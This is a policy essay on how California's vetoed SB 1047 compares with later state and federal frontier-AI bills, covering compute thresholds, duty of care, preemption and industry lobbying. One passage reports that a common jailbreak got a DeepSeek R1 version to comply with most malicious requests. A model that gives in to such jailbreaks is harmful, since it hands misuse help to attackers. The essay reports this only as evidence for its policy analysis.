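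That second number is a bigger problem for SB 1047 than the first. Under the bill, fine-tuning created a new covered model only if it cost more than $10 million. DeepSeek had greatly improved a model's reasoning for about 3% of that. Part of the improvement probably came from bringing out abilities that V3 already had, which a developer could test for before release. But SB 1047 did not count the computing used to run a model, so it could not have accounted for how much more a model might do when given longer to think.

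DeepSeek's safeguards were also weak. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that a common jailbreak got an updated version of R1 to comply with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. By then R1 was less capable than the best American models, so its compliance was less dangerous than theirs would have been. But Newsom had correctly predicted that a cheap model could be widely used, close to the frontier and poorly protected.

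Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one, spreads abilities to even smaller models. DeepSeek trained small models on about 800,000 examples, mostly generated by R1, and they became much better at reasoning. The machine learning researcher Ashwinee Panda, quoted by thezvi, called the veto message "remarkably prescient" because dangerous abilities would reach small models this way. But someone has to build the large model first, so a duty on its developer would apply when the ability first appears, earlier than a law that covered only small models.

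### How quickly does a threshold go out of date?

For a given level of capability, both the price of running a model and the computing needed to train one fall over time.

The cost of running AI models has fallen quickly, though estimates of the speed vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) cites one finding that the price of a given level of performance may be falling 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. It also cites an estimate of 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems, MATH 500, but only 3.23-fold on another, AIME 2024. Lower running costs let an attacker afford many more attempts at misuse, but they would not have changed whether SB 1047 covered a model, because coverage depended only on training.

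Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that developers need several times less training compute each year to reach the same capability, but warns against trusting the exact numbers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares estimates from Epoch, Dario Amodei, and Gundlach and colleagues, which roughly agree. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher estimate, based on the most efficient model to reach each level of capability.

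Suppose the first model that can reliably help with a dangerous task takes 10^27 operations to train. The last column gives the time until another developer could match it with 10^26, the lowest figure at which SB 1047 applied:

| Estimate | Compute needed halves every | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 8 months | 27 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 7.5 months | 25 months |
| Amodei | 6 months | 20 months |
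| MIRI | 2 months | 7 months |

So the bill would have covered the first developer with this ability but, within about two years or perhaps much sooner, none of its cheaper imitators. From 2027 a state agency could have lowered the compute threshold but not the $100 million minimum, which would still have exempted the imitators. The Legislature had chosen this minimum to protect startups. It could not both exempt startups and apply the duties to every dangerous model, and Newsom's message did not explain how he would have chosen between the two.

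### Where the dangerous abilities appeared first

The bill's threshold most needed to cover the first models with dangerous abilities, but in early 2025 it would probably have missed them. That February, OpenAI and Anthropic both gave warnings about biological weapons, OpenAI with deep research, a system based on its o3 model, and Anthropic with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a test of practical virology, o3 outperformed 94% of the experts. Anthropic says Claude 3.7 Sonnet used fewer than 10^26 operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars. OpenAI has not disclosed o3's figure, but o3 was not one of the two models that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 in mid-2025.

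The models trained with the most compute in that period also did not seem to be the most dangerous. Epoch estimates that Grok-3 took around three times as much compute to train as Claude Opus 4, but it was Opus 4's developer that added special protections against weapons misuse. Compute can distinguish a frontier model from one a thousand times smaller, but it is much less reliable for ranking frontier models by danger.

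These cases support Newsom's complaint about false security, but they suggest that a lower threshold would fix the problem, because all of these models were, or probably were, far above the 10^25 operations at which the EU's rules apply, and all came from a handful of wealthy companies. A threshold of 10^25 would have covered 33 known models by mid-2025, instead of two or three.

The evidence from 2026 is more favourable to the bill. Anthropic's newest model was the first to break into the UK AI Security Institute's small test network, and OpenAI's models were the first to break into its hardest one. Developers rarely publish what a single model costs to train, but these two can spend far more than almost anyone else. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, though that includes the cost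 of serving its customers. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has been growing fivefold a year, so a new flagship is now more likely to exceed 10^26 operations than one released in early 2025.

Cheaper models then catch up. The best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. A law that makes the first developer test for a dangerous ability, and publish enough about the results, could therefore give everyone else several months to prepare. That would be useful even if the law didn't cover the cheaper models when they arrived. But Newsom's warning about false security remains fair, because the public would have to understand that the threshold could do no more than this.

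### Did the bill ignore how people use AI?

Newsom wrote that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. Reporters quoted by thezvi gave the example of a large model handling customer service, while a smaller one might help run an electrical grid or deal with medical records.

This is true of Alder but not of its customers. Alder would have had to test its model even if every customer planned to use it only to answer questions about refunds. A shop that used the model this way would have had no duties, and Alder would not have had to repeat its tests for each shop. Alder also could not have known that every customer would use the model only for refunds. It would have been reasonable to exempt a large model that its developer confined to one harmless task, but few companies would spend $100 million to train such a model.

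The governor's concern about medical records and important decisions was a good reason for other laws, and he was already signing some, so SB 1047 did not need to cover those subjects. The California Governor's Office listed 17 AI bills from that month, including one that restricts how health insurers use AI to review treatment and another that requires some healthcare providers to tell patients when AI has written a message.

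Ball thought general rules on how AI is used would be worse than SB 1047. In Hyperdimensional, he wrote that California requires would-be state contractors to document all their uses of generative AI, and he feared that governments would extend such paperwork to every valuable use of a computer. The economist Samuel Hammond, also quoted by thezvi, predicted that the bill's opponents would regret rejecting a narrow law. So far, California's main law on frontier AI has stayed narrow.

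### What the governor's experts concluded

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked three academics to help the state develop the evidence he said the bill lacked. They were Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Joseph Gonzalez, who had signed a letter asking for the veto, became a senior adviser. Reviewers of the draft report included Yoshua Bengio, who had supported the bill, and Ion Stoica, who had opposed it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published on 17 June 2025, does not argue for or against any particular piece of legislation.

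Bommasani and colleagues largely agreed with Newsom about thresholds. They advised against using training compute alone because it is a poor guide to how many people use a model, algorithms keep improving, and reasoning models shift computing from training to use. But they also noted that a developer can estimate compute before training starts, so it knows in advance which duties will apply, and that the operator of a data centre may be able to check the figure. Test results come only after training, and evidence about a model's effect on society comes only after release. They concluded that compute might work best as a first filter to identify developers who deserve closer attention, which is close to how SB 1047 used it.

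They thought thresholds based on tested risks or the number of users were promising but hard to apply, because nobody had agreed which tests to trust and the developer of an open-weight model may not know how many people use it. They were sceptical of thresholds based on a company's size, and cited DeepSeek as a small company with a large influence. Three months later, Newsom accepted a threshold of that kind in SB 53, which combines a revenue limit with a compute threshold.

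Other experts disagreed about how much the flaws matter. Some commenters on the draft called compute thresholds necessary, while others wanted a stronger rejection of them. The Institute for Law & AI agreed in its comments that compute figures can become obsolete, but pointed out that every threshold divides a continuous quantity at a somewhat arbitrary point and that governments use thresholds in other fields anyway.

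The experts gave Newsom less support on evidence. He had praised federal guidance aimed at "demonstrable risks", but Bommasani and colleagues argued that good policy can also rely on predictions, simulations and comparisons with earlier technologies. They wrote that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without watching one explode. They recommended laws that produce evidence, such as requirements to publish information and report incidents. SB 1047 would have done some of this by making developers record their tests and report safety incidents to the state. It would also have required them to consider guidance from the federal agency that Newsom held up as a better example.

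They also did not produce a new forecast to serve as the "empirical trajectory analysis" Newsom had asked for. For AI's present abilities and risks they relied mainly on an international scientific review led by Bengio, which found that experts disagreed about whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. For policy guidance they drew on the history of the internet, tobacco and fossil fuels. But they reported that evidence of risks from biological weapons and loss of control had grown since the veto, even in the three months between their draft and final versions. A state that had to wait for agreement about AI's trajectory might never act, and they warned that the opportunity to set good rules might not last.

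The governor's experts made their strongest recommendations about transparency. They wanted developers to disclose more about their safety practices and testing, outsiders to check those claims, and the law to protect whistleblowers and independent researchers. Much of SB 1047 had served the same purposes through published protocols, annual audits and whistleblower rules, so on transparency the experts supported large parts of the bill the governor had vetoed.

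Bommasani and colleagues wrote much less about liability. They described lawsuits as a slow and piecemeal way to deal with a new technology, citing the Morris worm, which a graduate student released on the early internet in 1988. The government prosecuted him, but the security weaknesses that let the worm spread remained. They also noted that tobacco companies paid for decades of concealment through enormous legal settlements, and suggested that developers who published their safety practices and let others verify them could reduce their own exposure to lawsuits. Both points could support a duty that applies before anyone is hurt, but Bommasani and colleagues neither recommended nor advised against one.

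## Did the objections fade once the duty was dropped or proposed in Congress?

Later bills offer a rough test of what SB 1047's opponents disliked. If they mainly disliked the duty of care, they should have objected less to state laws without one, and if they mainly disliked a state setting the rules, they should have been more willing to accept a duty set by Congress.

### California leaves the duty out

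Wiener's next bill, SB 53, never contained a duty of care. He introduced it in January 2025 to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster, and added transparency rules in July, after the governor's experts had issued their report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 53* (2025), described the bill as taking a "light-touch approach" that set no particular standards for developers' safety plans. The July draft would have let a developer release a model that posed a catastrophic risk if the developer published its reasons, whereas SB 1047 would have banned the release of an unreasonably risky model.

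Opposition softened but did not disappear. Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the July draft, while the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed it unless amended. The Senate had passed the bill 37 to 0 in May, before it contained any rules for frontier developers.

The developers moved further than their trade groups. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, though it said it would have preferred a federal law. In August, OpenAI had written to Newsom asking California to treat companies that followed federal or European safety arrangements as complying with state rules. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI welcomed it as a step towards harmony with federal policy, and Meta called it a positive step. Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, said the law had some thoughtful provisions for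 startups, but objected that it still regulated how companies develop AI and encouraged states to lead.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | New York's RAISE Act (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Benefits "likely outweigh its costs" | Endorsed | Criticised the June text, welcomed the December deal |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked for changes, then welcomed it | Welcomed the December deal |
| Google | Opposed unless amended | No prominent public position | No prominent public position |
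| Meta | "Concerns", then sharper criticism | Called it a positive step | The AI Alliance, which it co-founded, opposed the June text |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Objected, with some praise | A partner attacked the June text |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Opposed | Opposed unless amended | Not applicable |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |

This pattern is consistent with the duty being a large part of the developers' complaint, but the comparison can't separate the duty's effect from other causes. SB 53 also omitted the shutdown requirement, the annual audits and the customer checks for cloud providers, and its penalties were much smaller. Congress had also come close to suspending state AI laws that summer, so a company might have accepted SB 53 because it expected less predictable rules from other states.

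### New York removes a ban, and Illinois adds audits

New York is a somewhat better test because a version of the duty was in the same bill at first and was later removed. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendment that Governor Hochul signed in March 2026 removed the ban before it could apply to anyone and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

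In June, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had complained that the bill was too broad and might impose multimillion-dollar fines on smaller companies for technical violations. Alex Bores, the Assembly member who sponsored it, replied that it did not apply to small companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both spoke favourably of the version Hochul agreed to in December, while still asking for a federal law. Anthropic's change of view is weak evidence that it had objected to the duty, because Clark had complained about breadth and fines, not the ban on unreasonable risk, and Anthropic had accepted a duty of care in 2024.

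OpenAI took a clearer position on liability in April 2026, when it supported Illinois's SB 3444, which Anthropic opposed. The bill would have protected frontier developers from liability for catastrophic harms if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that had published the reports but was merely careless would not have been liable, so the bill was close to the opposite of a duty of care.

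SB 315, which Illinois enacted in July, instead required annual outside audits, one of SB 1047's more burdensome requirements. OpenAI, a leading opponent of SB 1047, still endorsed the three states' common approach. By 2026, then, it was willing to accept audits in a state law, but it was still trying to limit liability for carelessness.

### Money in elections

Some of the opposition moved from legislatures to election campaigns. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited money on elections but can't coordinate with candidates), started in August 2025 and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its main backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. In November it chose Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first target. Its leaders said that bills like his would create a patchwork of state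 laws, slow American progress and help China.

By February 2026 the group had spent about $1.1 million on advertising against Bores. Much of the advertising attacked his former job at the software company Palantir, with little mention of AI. Meta had committed $65 million to its own super PACs, which support state politicians it considers friendly to the industry.

On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million that month to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Public First hoped to raise about $50 million, and a super PAC linked to it planned to spend $450,000 supporting Bores. By then, the groups opposed to stricter state rules had raised or committed $190 million, nearly four times what Public First hoped to raise.

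Leading the Future continued its campaign after Hochul agreed to remove the ban from Bores's bill. It would have had less reason to continue if the ban had been its only objection. But Bores was also promising further AI regulation in Congress, so the spending doesn't show how much the ban mattered to the donors.

### A federal duty, but no text

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed a federal duty of care in December 2025. Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes a duty on AI developers "to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users". This is broader than SB 1047 because the harm need not be catastrophic, but it may be narrower in another way, because most victims of a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid would not be users of the model.

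A duty closer to SB 1047's came up in Senate negotiations the following September. The participants were the Republican majority leader, John Thune; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks. According to Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, they discussed three main provisions:

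- Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.
- The federal government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.
- States could no longer enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons.

The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan. These powers made the Senate proposal at least as demanding as SB 1047, under which California would have needed a court order to block a release.

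On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill the following week. By the end of the month, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled. Cruz told them there was no bipartisan agreement, so the committee could not vote on a bill until after the November election.

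There is little sign that the duty itself caused the breakdown. Stan (2026) described the main fight in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* as being over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing, and Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, wanted the national laboratories to test the most powerful models. The negotiators had published no text, so companies had no definition of the duty, no penalty and no list of covered models to respond to. A company that said in 2024 that Congress should act could therefore still avoid saying whether it would accept this federal duty.

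Some objections would also have applied to a federal law. David Sacks warned of models queuing for a federal regulator's approval, and that warning applies more strongly to the Senate's proposed power to block releases than to SB 1047.

### The FRONTIER Act

The House's detailed proposal contained no general duty of care. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page June draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan that would block state laws for three years. The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against that draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group also complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

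Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a shorter bill, H.R. 9925, with narrower preemption. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and adds duties as a company grows:

| Level | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report safety incidents |
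| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework; annual compliance audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed outside verifier to judge whether the safeguards are adequate |

Alder, which trained one model for $150 million, would count only as a frontier developer. So would a laboratory with no product to sell, no matter how much it spent, because the higher levels require revenue as well as spending. A new Commerce Department official could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so the bill would be as slow as SB 1047 to cover dangerous models that become cheap to train.

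The verifiers come closest to enforcing a duty of care. They would assess whether a very large developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A developer could pass this test without taking reasonable care. Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $50 billion catastrophe. The expected harm is $500 million, so the model passes. Now suppose a $5 million safeguard would halve the risk. Learned Hand's formula would require the safeguard because it would avert $250 million of expected harm, but the model would meet the FRONTIER benchmark without it.

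A developer that failed the benchmark would not automatically break the law either. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for a very large developer that fails to hire a verifier, denies it access or misrepresents the response to the verifier's findings. A bad assessment would be published with redactions, and the verifier would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk.

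The secretary could then restrict or suspend the model, including its use inside the company. A provisional order could take effect immediately and last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. The developer could ask for a hearing within the department, but it could not go to court until the order became final, except on constitutional grounds. Y Combinator wrongly saw a threat of jail in SB 1047. This proposal does include one, of up to ten years in prison, but only for deliberately violating a specific order.

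### Would FRONTIER have blocked another SB 1047?

The preemption clause covers disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. Rep. Obernolte's office said a uniform standard on these subjects would prevent a patchwork of state regulations.

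A duty of care is not on the list. If Congress passed the July text and California then banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, the state would have a good argument that the ban survived. A developer would reply that a court can't judge its care without examining the protocols and tests that the federal law covers. The published protocols, audits and incident reports that SB 1047 attached to its duty would not survive. FRONTIER preserves generally applicable state laws, so people could still sue developers for ordinary negligence.

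Oddly, Congress would displace the state laws that developers had largely accepted and still allow the one they had fought. Most of the documents that would have made that law easier to enforce would be missing, however. The sponsors may not have intended this, and a later version could close the gap by adding one sentence.

Supporters of regulation were more worried about losing state laws. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on auditing, called FRONTIER the strongest federal proposal so far but wanted state laws to remain in force until their replacements were ready. The bill would give large developers a year to publish their frameworks, and verification would start even later, but it does not delay preemption to match.

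Other groups were more enthusiastic. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, quoted in Rep. Trahan's office's *What They’re Saying*, praised the bill's "coherent federal standard" and "light-touch" oversight. In 2024 the foundation had attacked an early draft of SB 1047 as too vague. FRONTIER's test of benefits against risks is hardly more precise, but it comes from Congress and lets technical specialists judge first. The bill also lacks a duty of care, so the foundation's change of view could support either explanation of the original opposition.

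### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic circulated a federal bill of its own, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. Like FRONTIER, it would require outside evaluators and displace state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. It differed most on who could stop a dangerous model:

| | SB 1047 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A state court, at the Attorney General's request | The commerce secretary, with later review by a court | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
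| How dangerous the model must be | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who sets standards for evaluators | A state agency, for auditors | The Commerce Department | Nobody |

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that the court could act only against a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and would not defer to the department or the evaluators. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the court would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, who had helped defend SB 1047 and was now general counsel of Encode, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving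 the model available.

The draft also went beyond FRONTIER by barring state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin said this would probably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. He is right if state courts can already suspend a model on those grounds, which is plausible but untested. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI objected that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.

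Hashim said the draft had better provisions than FRONTIER on security, escaped models and AI that automates AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft's preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was more worried about government action against itself than about the government's ability to control everyone. The government's action against two Anthropic models in June may have added to that worry. But the draft also applied to a federal agency the same limits on early enforcement and official standards that Anthropic had sought from California in 2024. As an alternative, Anthropic had accepted in 2024 that a court should ask, after a catastrophe, whether a developer had taken reasonable care, but neither Hashim nor Stanciuc reports a comparable duty in the 2026 draft.

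### Liability returns

Some members of Congress wanted to go further than SB 1047. In late September several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models that are misused, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue AI agents. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that in October a House Democrat released draft legislation to make it easier for injured people to sue developers, and that Senator Cantwell published a separate framework for catastrophic risks the same day.

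None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. FRONTIER went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November and promised the full text later.

### Which objections survived

The objection to a patchwork of state laws has persisted the most. OpenAI raised it against SB 1047, Leading the Future used it against Bores, and Obernolte gave it as a reason for FRONTIER. The fear of falling behind China also survived the removal of the duty, as did the claim that governments should regulate uses of AI rather than its development, which Andreessen Horowitz repeated against SB 53.

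Other objections lost most or all of their basis. Legislators had removed the perjury clause before SB 1047 reached Newsom, and a federal law would give companies no reason to leave California for Texas. Revenue thresholds addressed much of the concern about startups, and none of the three state laws requires developers to be able to shut down their models. Developers also have less reason to call "reasonable care" vague, since no state frontier law uses it as a standard. But when the RAISE Act still contained the ban on unreasonable risk, Hochul complained that it lacked specificity.

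OpenAI and Meta changed their public positions most, from opposing or criticising SB 1047 to welcoming SB 53. They could welcome SB 53 and still object to the duty, and OpenAI's support for the Illinois liability shield is direct evidence that it still wanted protection from claims of carelessness. Andreessen Horowitz changed least. It continued to object to state regulation of AI development even when the law required little more than disclosure.
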